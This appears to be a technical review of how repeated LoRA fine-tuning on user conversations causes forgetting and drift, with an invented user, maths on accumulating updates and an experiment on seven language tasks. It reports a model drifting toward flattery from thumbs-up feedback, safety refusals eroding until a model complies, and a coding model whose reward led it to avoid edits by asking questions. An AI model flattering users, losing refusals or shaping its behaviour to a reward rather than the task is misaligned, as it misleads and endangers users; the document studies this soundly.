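# Forgetting and preference drift when language models are repeatedly fine-tuned with LoRA on user data

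## Background: LoRA, user streams and what can be forgotten

Continual fine-tuning means repeatedly training a released language model as new data comes in. When the data comes from the model's own users, the usual aim is personalisation, so that the assistant learns how someone works and doesn't need reminding. A common method is to leave the released model's weights unchanged and train a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, which takes less compute. The training can also have unintended effects, such as making the model worse at arithmetic or more likely to agree with people. Researchers call such losses forgetting, and they use drift to mean the model's movement away from its released state.

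Ines is an invented user who writes grant applications for a regional museum. Her assistant starts from a base model, meaning the model as its developer released it, and every night a program trains it on the day's conversations. On Monday she asks for plain prose, with short paragraphs and no superlatives. On Tuesday she corrects the arts council's deadline, which has moved from 1 March to 15 March. On Wednesday and Thursday she has no museum work and asks for help with a speech for her brother's wedding, which she wants full of jokes and exclamation marks. On Friday the council wants a long budget narrative, so she tells the assistant to be more expansive. All week, without thinking about it, she clicks the thumbs-up more often on replies that praise her drafts.

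By Sunday the assistant should write plainly, know the new deadline and no longer use the wedding voice. No one, including Ines, asked for more praise. The log alone doesn't show whether Friday's instruction replaces Monday's or applies to only one document.

The nightly program is realistic enough. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for software developers. A language model reads the transcripts and extracts short statements of what there is to learn from them, then writes twenty practice conversations for each statement in varied wording. The program trains a LoRA adapter on these conversations. A project history of four long conversations yielded about 18,000 practice conversations. Training took 1.5 hours on a data-centre GPU or 8.2 hours on a consumer card, so either could finish overnight.

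### How LoRA changes a model

A language model turns the text so far into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Fine-tuning takes an example text, checks how much probability the model assigned to each token that really came next, and nudges the weights so that this probability rises. Full fine-tuning nudges all of them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze the original weights and trained a correction in their place. For a weight matrix $W_0$ the corrected matrix is

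$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ is a constant that sets the scale. The number $r$ is the rank, and small values keep the correction cheap. A 4096 by 4096 matrix holds 16.8 million values. At rank 8, $B$ is 4096 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 4096, which makes 65,536 trainable values, about 0.4% of the original.

Hu and colleagues fill $A$ with random numbers and $B$ with zeros. The product $BA$ is then zero, so before training the model's output exactly equals the base model's. (The gradient for $A$ has $B$ as a factor, so the first step changes only $B$.) Any later difference between Ines's assistant and the base model therefore comes from training.

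LoRA suits personalisation because each customised version takes little storage. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file for one version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred versions then need about 354 gigabytes, including the shared base model, against 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. Schulman (2025) found in *LoRA Without Regret* that LoRA performs the same as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, but falls behind once the data exceeds what the adapter can hold. A day of Ines's chats is far below that limit, but years of them might exceed it.

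On Tuesday night, the provider can either keep training Monday's adapter, using one shared adapter for the whole week, or merge Monday's $BA$ into the model's weights and train a fresh adapter on top. If it merges every night, the model contains seven merged adapters by Sunday. The provider can later subtract any merged adapter if it has kept the file. But Thursday's adapter was trained on a model that included Wednesday's, so subtracting only Wednesday's leaves Thursday's update applied to a model it wasn't trained on.

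After each new conversation, Dennis and colleagues train a new adapter from the base model on facts from every conversation so far. Retention stayed at 80–82% across their cycles, which is encouraging for this method but is little evidence about an adapter that is trained repeatedly without being reset. Their method also takes more compute as the history grows.

### User streams and task sequences

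Most experiments on continual learning use a sequence of labelled tasks, such as a few thousand film reviews followed by a few thousand maths problems. Each task has its own test set, and the boundaries between tasks are known. Ines's week has no such tasks or test sets. It is a user stream, meaning the time-ordered record of one or more users' messages, choices and feedback, with topics mixed together and no marked boundaries. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a journalist's account of the field, makes the same point about the world in general, where nothing marks when "one chunk of information ends and another begins".

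*SPRInG* (Kim and Kim, 2026) points out that standard methods can mistake noise from a passing context for useful information, because unfamiliar text produces high loss or high uncertainty. The wedding speech is probably the most surprising text of Ines's week, so a method that prioritizes surprising examples would train hardest on the two days that matter least.

A user stream can also contain contradictions. The right response to "Draft the introduction" is short on Monday and long on Friday. If the model cannot tell the two situations apart from the prompt, no setting of the weights gets both right, and the order of training determines which response it gives. Ines can also only rate replies that the current model produced, so each night's update affects the data used in later training. This doesn't happen with a fixed sequence of datasets.

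### Three kinds of loss

Forgetting, in the broad sense, is any loss of performance or behaviour that a model had before an update. In 1989, psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network to add one to a digit, then trained it only on adding two. Within a few rounds of the new training, it got most of the earlier sums wrong. They named this effect catastrophic interference, and later researchers call it catastrophic forgetting.

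Fine-tuning can make a deployed assistant forget more than the previous lesson. The assistant can lose general skills from the base model, such as Spanish or algebra. If Ines doesn't ask for these this week, nothing in the week's data protects them. The assistant can also forget lessons from earlier in the stream, such as the plain style and the new deadline, as it learns later ones. Finally, it can lose the base model's behaviors, such as its tone, its refusals of harmful requests and its willingness to tell a user she is wrong. People rarely think of these behaviors as tasks, so they are easy to leave out of a test.

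Dennis and colleagues, for example, tested their nightly system for developers only on recall of what the user had taught the model. They skipped general benchmarks because the method deliberately redirects capacity towards the user, which seems more like a reason to run them. They acknowledge that they did not measure refusals either, and recommend auditing every adapter in production. Thomas S. (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, used a better protocol, saving a checkpoint after each round of LoRA training and scoring it on the current task, all earlier tasks and a fixed reference set. In some cases, harmful adaptation showed up on the reference set but not in the task scores.

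### Preference change and preference drift

Some of what looks like forgetting is what the user wants. If Ines really now prefers expansive prose, an assistant that keeps writing in Monday's style is failing her. Yoo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Low-Rank Adapters for LLM-based Generative Recommender Systems*, likewise argue that in recommendation, outdated preferences can harm performance once a user's interests have shifted.

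A preference change is a real change in what the user wants. Preference drift is an unintended change in what the model favours, such as the growing praise in Ines's replies. The literature confusingly uses "preference drift" for both. Kim and Kim use it for changes in users' interests, which they want the model to follow, while other work uses it for a fault in the model.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes an example of this fault in a commercial coding tool. Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on signals from its users' behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, and code it never wrote was not penalised. Training therefore pushed Composer towards asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and its rate of editing began to fall. The company noticed this through monitoring and changed the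 reward. The episode shows that ordinary feedback can change a model's behaviour in ways its users never asked for, but it is not evidence about LoRA, because Composer is one model for all users and its updates go to all the weights.

### Measuring drift and forgetting

Researchers measure movement away from the base model in the weights, in the activations or in the outputs.

L2 drift is the simplest measure of drift. It is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the current weights and the base weights. For a matrix, this is the Frobenius norm, written $\|W-W_0\|_F$. If one entry has changed by 0.3, another by −0.4 and the rest not at all, the drift is 0.5. For a single unmerged adapter, the drift equals the norm of $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$. It can't be judged from the size of $A$ alone, because $A$ starts out random while the drift is still zero. L2 drift takes little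 compute because it needs no test inputs, but for the same reason it doesn't show which abilities have changed.

Representation drift is the change in a model's internal activations for the same text after an update. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (Wu, 2026) measures it on general maths and code inputs as a relative root-mean-square change, which is the typical size of the change divided by the typical size of the original activations. A value of 100% means that the change is as large as the original activations.

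Output drift compares the probabilities for the next token, usually by KL divergence. For two distributions $p$ and $q$, Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, gives the standard formula:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p,q)=\sum_i p(i)\log\frac{p(i)}{q(i)}$$

Suppose that, after a harmful request, the base model puts 0.9 on a word that begins a refusal and 0.1 on a word that begins compliance, while the updated model puts 0.5 on each. Using natural logarithms, the KL divergence is 0.37 with the base model as $p$ and 0.51 with the updated model as $p$. Because the measure is not symmetric, a KL figure means little without knowing which model is $p$. In practice researchers average it over many positions in a fixed set of texts, and the choice of texts matters a great deal. Ines wants output drift on museum prompts, since a new style is a change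 in output, but she presumably wants none on requests for dangerous chemistry.

None of these numbers is a loss in itself. For that, somebody has to run tests. The basic forgetting score takes each earlier lesson, subtracts its score now from its score just after the model learned it, and averages over the lessons. (Some papers subtract from the best score so far instead.) Ines's week might come out like this, in made-up percentages:

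| Test | Base model | After Monday | After Tuesday | After Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain style | 20 | 90 | 88 | 70 |
| New deadline | 0 | 0 | 80 | 75 |
| School mathematics | 60 | 60 | 59 | 54 |
| Refusal of harmful requests | 98 | 98 | 97 | 91 |

The style lesson has dropped from 90 to 70 and the deadline from 80 to 75, so the forgetting score is (20 + 5) / 2 = 12.5 points. Mathematics has dropped by 6 points and refusals by 7, but the score excludes both because the model didn't learn them from Ines. The 20-point drop in plain style counts as damage even if Friday's request was a real change of mind. In a task sequence, the datasets determine which lessons to score, but in a user stream somebody has to choose them, and the score depends on that choice.

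### The case for weights over retrieval

A service can avoid all of these problems with retrieval. It stores the user's history outside the model, searches it when a new question arrives, and pastes the relevant pieces into the prompt. This leaves the weights unchanged. When the arts council moves its deadline again, the service only has to edit one stored note.

The case against relying on it alone is partly that it uses more tokens. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, a podcast interview with the founders of the start-up Engram, Dan Biderman says that a model trained on a team's data can answer in 100 tokens what the best frontier models need 100,000 to work out. He is selling the product, and that is surely a favourable case. The more interesting argument is that some knowledge isn't in any single document. How Ines likes her paragraphs written is spread over hundreds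 of small corrections, and a search for "paragraph" will not find it.

Dennis and colleagues compared nightly training with compaction, in which the assistant repeatedly summarises its own history to fit the prompt. After three rounds of summary, the model answered 36.8% of questions about the original conversation, against 80.4% for the trained adapter with no history in the prompt. With the full original conversation in the prompt, the model answered 90.1%. They ran no retrieval system, so their claim that retrieval can only defer the problem is untested. The ten conversations were all synthetic and about software.

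On the user's standing preferences, the adapter scored 94.3% and the full conversation 91.1%, a difference within the margin of error. On specific project facts, the adapter scored 78.2% and the full conversation 89.3%. Weights seem to store habits well and specific facts less well. This fits the proposal in *On the Scaling of PEFT* (Mind Lab, 2026) that adapters carry preferences, skills and tool habits, while facts and documents stay in an external store. Biderman concedes in the Sequoia Capital interview that it is challenging to imprint facts that change all the time. His Engram colleague Morris warns, in AI Engineer's summary of his talks, that training on a narrow set of documents can produce nearly perfect memorisation while damaging answers to unfamiliar questions.

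Kim and Kim also tested a combination of the two on text written by real users. Mixing an adapter's predictions with predictions informed by retrieved history improved on the adapter alone by up to 23.2%. For Ines, it probably makes sense to keep the deadline in the store and use the adapter for the plain prose style.

### Who updates weights in 2026

Hardly anyone fine-tunes a separate model for each user, as far as public documents show. OpenAI's help article *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps as the material for personalisation. Training on users' chats falls under a separate setting, "Improve the model for everyone", which concerns the model that all users share. Anthropic describes a memory that saves details from chats and brings them into later conversations. Neither company states outright that each user's weights stay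 fixed. Dennis and colleagues say that this is true of the major platforms, but they cite no survey, and nobody seems to have published a count.

Cursor uses user feedback to update Composer, a model shared by all its users. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor can ship a new version as often as every five hours, after training it on billions of tokens of user interaction and checking it against test suites. The company is only exploring versions for particular organisations.

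Engram comes closest to Ines's situation. According to Quartz (2026), the company launched in June with $98 million in funding and early partnerships with Microsoft, Notion and the legal AI company Harvey. Its founders told Sequoia Capital that they train a model for each team on the team's documents and conversations with AI agents, using LoRA and other kinds of adapter. They started with teams because teams keep more context than individuals do and organize it better. Biderman said every person's computer and phone was a later target.

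## Theory: how repeated low-rank updates add up

One night's update to Ines's assistant is small, but a provider that trains every night will apply hundreds of such updates. The model's total distance from its base depends on the directions of these updates as well as their sizes. Any resulting damage depends on which abilities relied on the weights that changed.

### Adding up the steps

Write $\Delta_t$ for the change in the weights at step $t$. After $T$ steps the weights are $W_0+\Delta_1+\dots+\Delta_T$, and the squared L2 drift is

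$$\|W_T-W_0\|_F^2=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|\Delta_t\|_F^2+2\sum_{s<t}\langle\Delta_s,\Delta_t\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies two updates entry by entry and adds the results. It is positive when the updates point partly in the same direction, zero when they are orthogonal and negative when one undoes part of the other. Dividing it by the two norms gives the cosine of the angle between them. Wu uses the same identity for changes in activations. The identity follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any data and any optimiser, including a stream of user data.

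For 1,000 steps, each of norm 0.01, the squared norms add up to 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1. If all the steps are orthogonal, their inner products are zero and the drift is √0.1, or about 0.32. If they all point the same way, the 499,500 pairs add another 99.9 and the drift is √100 = 10. If every second step reverses the one before it, the drift is zero, even though the number and size of the steps are the same.

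Real steps fall somewhere in between. With steps of norm $\epsilon$ and an average cosine of $c$ between pairs, the squared drift is $T\epsilon^2(1+(T-1)c)$. For steps of 0.01, the drift comes to:

| Average cosine | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 10.00 | 100.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 1.05 | 10.05 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| −0.0001 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

Two updates with a cosine similarity of 0.01 are 89.4 degrees apart, so they look unrelated. But if every pair of updates has this similarity, the total drift is more than three times what orthogonal updates would produce after 1,000 steps, and about ten times after 10,000.

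Repeated updates could explain the growing praise in Ines's replies. Suppose each update has one part of norm 0.001 that always pushes in the same direction, towards praise, and an unrelated part of norm 0.01 that points in a new direction each time. No single update would look as if it was about praise, because the unrelated part is ten times larger. After 100 updates, each part has moved the model by a total of 0.1. After 1,000, the praise part has moved it by 1 and the unrelated part by 0.32.

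There is some reason to expect LoRA updates to align. *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera, 2026) considers two adapters that start from different random values and learn the same task on the same model. Because both runs reduce the same loss, their updates share a downhill component, and the average cosine between them is positive. The proof holds the gradient fixed at its starting value, which is reasonable only early in training, and it doesn't cover the final updates from AdamW, a very common optimiser. The gradient also changes over a stream of user data. Once the assistant writes plain prose, another request for plain prose produces little loss and so only a small update. A thumbs-up for praise may be different, because that reward can continue however much praise the assistant already gives.

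Das Biswas, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say in *ELLA* that successive LoRA updates tend to align with the main directions of the accumulated earlier ones, and that this overlap drives forgetting. Measurements from other kinds of training look more like a random walk, or even a confined one. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) tracked one layer of the model OpenCoder during its original training. If successive steps had been independent, the distance the weights moved would have grown with the square root of the number of steps. Over 1,000 steps, the weights moved 0.51–0.67 times as far as independent steps would have taken them. Over stretches of 20,000–30,000 steps, this ratio fell from 0.65 early in training to 0.30 late in training, so the steps cancelled each other more as training went on.

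*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) tracked the weights of models trained with evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes to the weights and combines them according to how well they score. In the large weight matrices, the squared distance from the starting weights grew linearly with the number of steps, as in a random walk. The smaller vectors that rescale activations moved quickly and then stopped, as one would expect if the loss pushed them back.

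Neither result is about LoRA or user data, and the difference probably matters. Original training draws on much the same mix of text throughout, so when a weight moves too far, the loss rises and later steps correct it. Ines's chats don't exercise algebra, so training on them won't correct an update that damages it, and the next update may damage it further. For abilities the chats don't exercise, it is safer to guess that the updates add up like a random walk with some persistent bias than that they cancel out.

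### Why the factors are the wrong thing to measure

The file for a LoRA adapter contains $A$ and $B$, so it is tempting to track their norms. But the model only ever uses the product (take the constant $\alpha/r$ as part of $B$). For any invertible $r$ by $r$ matrix $C$,

$$BA=(BC)(C^{-1}A)$$

so infinitely many pairs of factors give the same model. Say $A$ and $B$ both have norm 1. Multiply $B$ by 10 and divide $A$ by 10, and the combined norm of the factors rises from 1.41 to 10, while every output stays the same. Or flip the sign of every entry in the original pair. The factors have then moved a distance of 2.83 and the model hasn't moved at all. The opposite mistake is possible too: if $A$ has norm 10, a change of 0.01 in $B$ can move the product by 0.1.

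Measuring the product takes little computation because it doesn't require building the full matrix. Its squared norm is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $(B^\top B)(AA^\top)$, and at rank 8 both brackets are 8 by 8 matrices. The inner product of two saved adapters is the trace of $(B_1^\top B_2)(A_2A_1^\top)$. A provider that has kept all of Ines's merged adapters can therefore compute every term of the accumulation identity from the files. For the whole model, it adds the squared norms over all the adapted matrices. *W2T* (2026) describes each adapter by the singular value decomposition of its product, which splits the update into separate pairs of input and output directions, each with a size. This description doesn't depend on how the scale is divided between the factors.

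The scale of the factors does affect the next update. If $G$ is the gradient with respect to the full matrix and $\eta$ the learning rate, one small step of ordinary gradient descent on both factors changes the product by about

$$-\eta\,(GA^\top A+BB^\top G)$$

Making $B$ ten times larger and $A$ ten times smaller shrinks the first term a hundredfold and enlarges the second a hundredfold. *LoRA Done RITE* (2024) finds that most of the common optimisers for LoRA have this problem even under simple rescaling like this. Two copies of Ines's assistant that behave identically on Monday night can therefore behave differently on Tuesday after identical training on the same chats.

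### One shared adapter or many merged ones

Suppose the provider keeps training Monday's adapter on Tuesday. If the factors change by $\delta B$ and $\delta A$, the model's weights change by

$$\delta B\,A+B\,\delta A+\delta B\,\delta A$$

In a layer with 4,096 inputs and rank 8, $A$ reduces the input to eight numbers and $B$ turns them into a correction. The term $\delta B\,A$ changes the correction produced by the input features that the adapter learned to detect on Monday, and $B\,\delta A$ changes which features trigger Monday's correction. The new deadline and the plain prose style must share the same eight channels, and the total update to each weight matrix still has rank at most 8, however many nights training continues.

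When each night's adapter is merged into the weights, the rank of the total update can grow by 8 a night, reaching 56 after seven nights. After 512 nights, or about seventeen months, it can reach 4,096, the full rank of the matrix. By then the sum is no longer restricted to low rank, although each night's update still is. The 512 saved adapters would together hold twice as many values as the matrix they modify.

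The shared adapter's rank can be too low to fit both old and new lessons, and Wu derives a lower bound on the damage when this happens. For fixed inputs to a layer, an adapter of rank $r$ cannot produce all the output changes the lessons need if those changes have more than $r$ independent directions. In the simplest case, the rank is 1, and Monday's and Tuesday's lessons each need a change of size 1, in orthogonal output directions. An adapter that fits Tuesday's lesson exactly then produces none of the change that Monday's needs. Two merged rank-1 adapters could produce both changes.

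Merging a fresh adapter after each round of training could still damage earlier lessons, because the adapter also changes the model's response to old inputs and nothing in the new training data prevents this. Wu likewise notes that higher rank removes the obstruction but doesn't guarantee that training will find a solution that preserves earlier lessons. In Wu's experiments, however, merging retained those lessons better than the shared adapter did.

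The derivation assumes fixed inputs and a definite target for each lesson, and neither assumption holds for a stream of user data. Training changes the earlier layers, which changes the inputs to the later ones. When Ines's instructions contradict each other, as Monday's and Friday's do, there is no single target to fit, whatever the rank of the update.

### From distance to damage

So far this is all geometry. To find out what a displacement costs, take an ability that the base model had, such as algebra, and let $L$ be its loss on algebra problems. Write the total change to the weights as one long vector $\Delta$. For a small change, the loss rises by about

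$$L(W_0+\Delta)-L(W_0)\approx g^\top\Delta+\tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the old loss. The matrix $H$, called the Hessian, contains its second derivatives, which describe how the slope changes as the weights move. If the old training ended near a minimum, $g$ is close to zero, and only the second term remains. It equals half the squared drift times the curvature in the direction of the change:

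$$\tfrac12\,\kappa\,\|\Delta\|^2,\qquad \kappa=\frac{\Delta^\top H\Delta}{\|\Delta\|^2}$$

A drift of 0.1 raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 in a direction with curvature 100, but by only 0.00005 in a direction with curvature 0.01, a difference of a factor of 10,000. If the loss per token rises by 0.5, the probability of the right token falls, on a geometric average, to 61% of what it was, which would ruin most algebra. A rise of 0.00005 would be too small to notice. The model would have to drift by 10, a hundred times as far, to raise the loss by 0.5 in the flatter direction.

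Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020) show in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* that the loss rises by at most half the largest curvature times the squared drift. If the largest curvature is 100 and the provider can tolerate a rise of 0.01, it has to keep drift below 0.014. Without a limit on curvature, keeping drift that small doesn't guarantee a small rise in loss. A weight penalty that keeps the model near an anchor can guarantee no more than this bound does. Large drift doesn't prove that an old ability has been damaged, because the model may have moved a long way in directions that the ability doesn't use.

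Curvature also affects how updates combine. *Local vs Global continual learning* (2024) expands the old loss over a series of updates and finds that each new update interacts with the sum of all the earlier ones through the old loss's Hessian. Two orthogonal updates can therefore raise the old loss by more than the sum of their separate effects. For example, suppose a model has two weights, and its old loss has curvature 100 when both weights rise together and zero when one rises as the other falls. An update that adds 0.1 to the first weight raises the old loss by 0.25. If the next update adds 0.1 to the second weight, the total increase is 1.0. If it subtracts 0.1 instead, the total increase is zero, although the L2 drift is 0.14 in both cases.

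### Which directions training takes

*On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a new task's update aligns closely with the old task's steep directions. In the networks it tested, nearly 10% of the update, measured by squared length, lay in the steepest 0.06% of directions. This alignment made forgetting roughly a thousand times worse than a random change of the same size would. It appeared even when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of text. These results contradict the reasoning of Mirzadeh and colleagues, who expected their bound to be loose because they thought the update would be more or less random with respect to the steep directions, and a random vector in a space with millions of dimensions has only a tiny component along any particular one.

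Their explanation is that training leaves a network's weight matrices close to low rank. The old task's steep directions and the new task's gradients both pass through these matrices, so they end up in the same small subspace. They prove this for networks without nonlinearities, and their experiments used gradient descent with no protection against forgetting. They didn't test LoRA on a large language model, but the explanation probably applies to Ines's updates too, since their gradients also pass through the base model's matrices.

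In *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less*, Shu, Mu and Dai (2026) mathematically separate the effect of an update's size on forgetting from the effect of its direction. They compare an ordinary gradient step with one estimated by nudging the weights in random directions and measuring how the loss changes, and they scale both to the same expected squared norm. With few random directions, the old loss has roughly average curvature along the estimated step. The estimated step therefore causes less forgetting whenever the old loss has above-average curvature along the true gradient, which is what Peng and colleagues observed. But it also produces much less learning. With 65,536 trainable values and ten random directions, their formula implies that it moves on average only about 1.2% as far along the true gradient as an ordinary step.

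Experiments that deliberately change curvature give better evidence that it matters. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with a method that favours flat regions of the loss, then fine-tuned them on code. At the same fine-tuning loss, these models forgot 80% less than conventionally trained ones. The gain came from lower curvature in the direction of fine-tuning, and the fine-tuning steps were no shorter. In a model with a billion weights, a short phase of the same method cut forgetting by 31% after maths training but didn't help after training on music text. A provider that starts from somebody else's base model can't choose its curvature.

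Curvature may also differ between refusals and other abilities. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) estimated the largest curvature after fine-tuning on several safety and capability tasks, to see whether it could explain why safety training is easier to undo. The safety dataset with lower curvature, SaferDialogues, was also the one the models forgot less. Each estimate used only 50 training examples, so this is suggestive at best.

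### Where the approximation breaks down

The quadratic formula assumes that the old gradient is near zero, the step is small and the curvature stays fixed. Training on a long stream of user data could violate all three assumptions.

Developers train refusals until they are good enough, which may be far from a minimum of the loss on refusals. One night of training on plain prose may not reach a minimum of its loss either. The term $g^\top\Delta$ then matters, and it grows in proportion to drift instead of its square. If the gradient has norm 1 and the update points in the same direction, a drift of 0.1 adds 0.1 to the loss, which is 2,000 times the quadratic increase in the flat direction above. This term can also be negative, in which case later training improves the old ability.

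For larger steps, the evidence is mixed. Watts and colleagues compared the quadratic prediction with the measured loss in models with 60 million weights. The prediction was accurate at low fine-tuning learning rates and usually overestimated the loss at high ones, so it worked as a rough upper limit. It was also less accurate for models with longer original training, and the models people actually use are trained for a long time.

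The curvature is itself hard to measure. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimated it for models with up to 100 billion weights. They found that ignoring the interactions between blocks of the model, a common shortcut, can produce errors as large as the curvature itself. A damage estimate added up layer by layer may therefore be badly wrong.

Measuring how far the model can move before the loss rises takes less computation. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, search along the direction of an update for the smallest step that increases the loss, which usually takes five or six forward passes and no gradients. The search can use the original training loss even while the model is being fine-tuned on something else. In their experiments, school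 mathematics improved when the model left the region where the original loss stayed low, but performance on a broad knowledge test was better when it stayed inside. A nightly program could run the same search on a fixed set of old prompts, but would have to repeat it regularly because the curvature can change as the weights change.

Even an accurate loss estimate doesn't show when a behaviour will change. A model that always picks the most probable token gives the same answer until another token overtakes it. Wu shows that, if the output layer stays frozen, the gap between two tokens' scores changes by exactly the dot product of the activation change and the difference between their output vectors. In the earlier example, the base model puts 0.9 on refusing and 0.1 on complying, so the gap is ln 9, or about 2.2. If each update reduces the gap by 0.01, the assistant keeps refusing for 219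 updates and complies after the 220th. With one update a night, a pass-or-fail test would show no change for seven months, even though the loss on the refusal rose the whole time.

### Overlap, rank and running out of dimensions

The Hessian covers the entire model at once. Wu also derives an exact identity for a single layer that makes it easier to see why some updates are harmless. Let $D$ be the update to the layer's weight matrix and $x_i$ the inputs that reach the layer when the model handles old prompts. Split $D$ by singular value decomposition into input directions $v_j$ with sizes $\sigma_j$. The total squared change in the layer's outputs is

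$$\sum_i\|Dx_i\|^2=\sum_j\sigma_j^2\sum_i(v_j^\top x_i)^2$$

Each direction in an update contributes to the squared change in output by its squared size times its overlap with the old inputs, so the change doesn't depend directly on the update's rank. For example, if an old input has length 10, a rank-1 update of Frobenius norm 0.1 aligned with it changes the output by 1. A rank-100 update with 100 directions of size 0.01 has the same norm, but it doesn't change the output if every direction is orthogonal to the input.

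The identity is exact only while the old inputs to the layer stay the same. LoRA usually changes many layers, so the inputs to later layers also shift, and the formula omits the effect of that shift. The formula also needs a list of old inputs, which someone has to choose from the user stream, and it does not measure the disturbance on inputs left off the list.

Rank can still matter indirectly, because a higher rank gives training more directions to use. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues, 2026) fully solves a simplified case in which a small network learns one task by ordinary training and then a related one through LoRA. Raising the rank improves performance on the new task only until the adapter has enough dimensions to represent it, but forgetting keeps growing with rank. This is consistent with Wu's identity, which takes the update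 as given. Ines's stream meets none of the conditions the derivation requires: random Gaussian inputs, exactly two tasks, a separate frozen output for the old task, and a network that is told which task it faces.

Steele (2026), in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, argues that rank hardly affects forgetting when tasks use very different directions. In synthetic tests, forgetting barely varied between ranks 1 and 32. In real language tasks, it was 8.8% at rank 4, 11.1% at rank 8 and 10.8% at rank 16, with large error bars. It is hard to conclude much from Steele's fitted formula, because forgetting in it increases as the tasks' directions move further apart, the opposite of what we would expect from interference. Low rank by itself seems to give little protection against forgetting, and a high rank doesn't necessarily make it worse.

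If overlap is what does the damage, it would be nice to give every update its own directions. Welch's bound, a result from signal processing in the 1970s that Wu applies to task updates, shows when this becomes impossible. Scale $m$ updates to length 1 and let $q$ be the number of dimensions they span together. When $m$ is larger than $q$, the average squared cosine between pairs is at least

$$\frac{m-q}{q(m-1)}$$

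The proof uses the $m$ by $m$ matrix of cosines, which has ones on the diagonal. Its eigenvalues add up to $m$ and at most $q$ of them are nonzero, so their squares add up to at least $m^2/q$. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squared entries. Subtracting the $m$ diagonal ones and dividing by the number of remaining entries, $m(m-1)$, gives the bound. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) gives a matching bound for the worst pair.

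If 365 nightly updates all lie in the same 8 dimensions, the average squared cosine between pairs of updates is at least 0.12, which corresponds to a typical cosine of at least 0.35. In 100 dimensions, the minimum typical cosine is 0.09. In 365 or more dimensions, the minimum is zero.

A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million dimensions, so in principle a year of updates has plenty of space. The rank of 8 is not the $q$ in this formula, because two updates of rank 8 can point in many different directions. The available space depends on how many dimensions training uses, and the results of Peng and colleagues suggest that it uses far fewer than 16.8 million. There are also only 4,096 independent input directions. If each merged adapter uses eight new ones, all of them are taken after 512 nights, and the next adapter has to respond to directions that earlier ones already respond to. A shared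 adapter reuses its input directions from the second night, because each update starts from the old factors.

The Welch bound concerns squared cosines, which have no sign, so it doesn't determine whether overlapping updates add up or cancel. Das Biswas and colleagues argue that overlap destroys earlier learning only when it is with the strong, task-specific directions of earlier updates, and that overlap elsewhere lets learning one task help with another. If Ines corrects a budget narrative and her introductions also improve, the two tasks must share some directions.

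## Controlled experiments: drift measured over a sequence of tasks

In October 2026, Wu trained a large language model on seven tasks in a row and measured after each one how far its activations had moved from those of the base model. The tasks came from a linguistics competition. The model was given the dictionary form of a word and some grammatical features, and had to produce the inflected form, such as "went" for "go" in the past tense. The languages were, in order, Northern Sami, Navajo, Armenian, Gulf Arabic, Albanian, Macedonian and Amharic. Most of this was new to the model, and scoring is easy because each answer is either right or wrong.

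Wu ran the sequence three times with the same 5,000 examples per language, in the same order and for the same number of steps, changing only where the updates were stored. One run trained a shared adapter of rank 16, and another trained merged adapters of the same shape, one for each language. The third trained an unusual part of the model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next: an N-gram memory alongside the main network of 125 billion weights. The memory is a table of 320 million rows. At each token, the model looks up rows by the last two and last three tokens and adds the result to the activations near the start of the network. Training in the third run could change only the rows looked up for the current language's examples.

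The training data contained no general maths or code, so Wu used 128 competition maths problems and 64 programming problems to test how the model changed on material outside its training. The table below gives the representation drift on these problems as a percentage of the size of the original activations, measured at the end of the prompt, just before the output layer.

| After task | Maths: shared | Maths: merged | Maths: memory table | Code: shared | Code: merged | Code: memory table |
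|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.5 | 45.0 | 25.2 | 24.9 | 25.1 | 13.4 |
| 2 | 49.3 | 48.7 | 22.2 | 25.9 | 27.2 | 14.7 |
| 3 | 74.7 | 52.4 | 24.8 | 30.1 | 29.4 | 14.7 |
| 4 | 68.6 | 67.1 | 21.0 | 32.4 | 31.0 | 14.2 |
| 5 | 66.6 | 76.2 | 26.1 | 35.5 | 32.4 | 14.2 |
| 6 | 84.6 | 60.3 | 26.2 | 38.1 | 33.6 | 15.1 |
| 7 | 97.3 | 64.4 | 26.4 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 15.1 |

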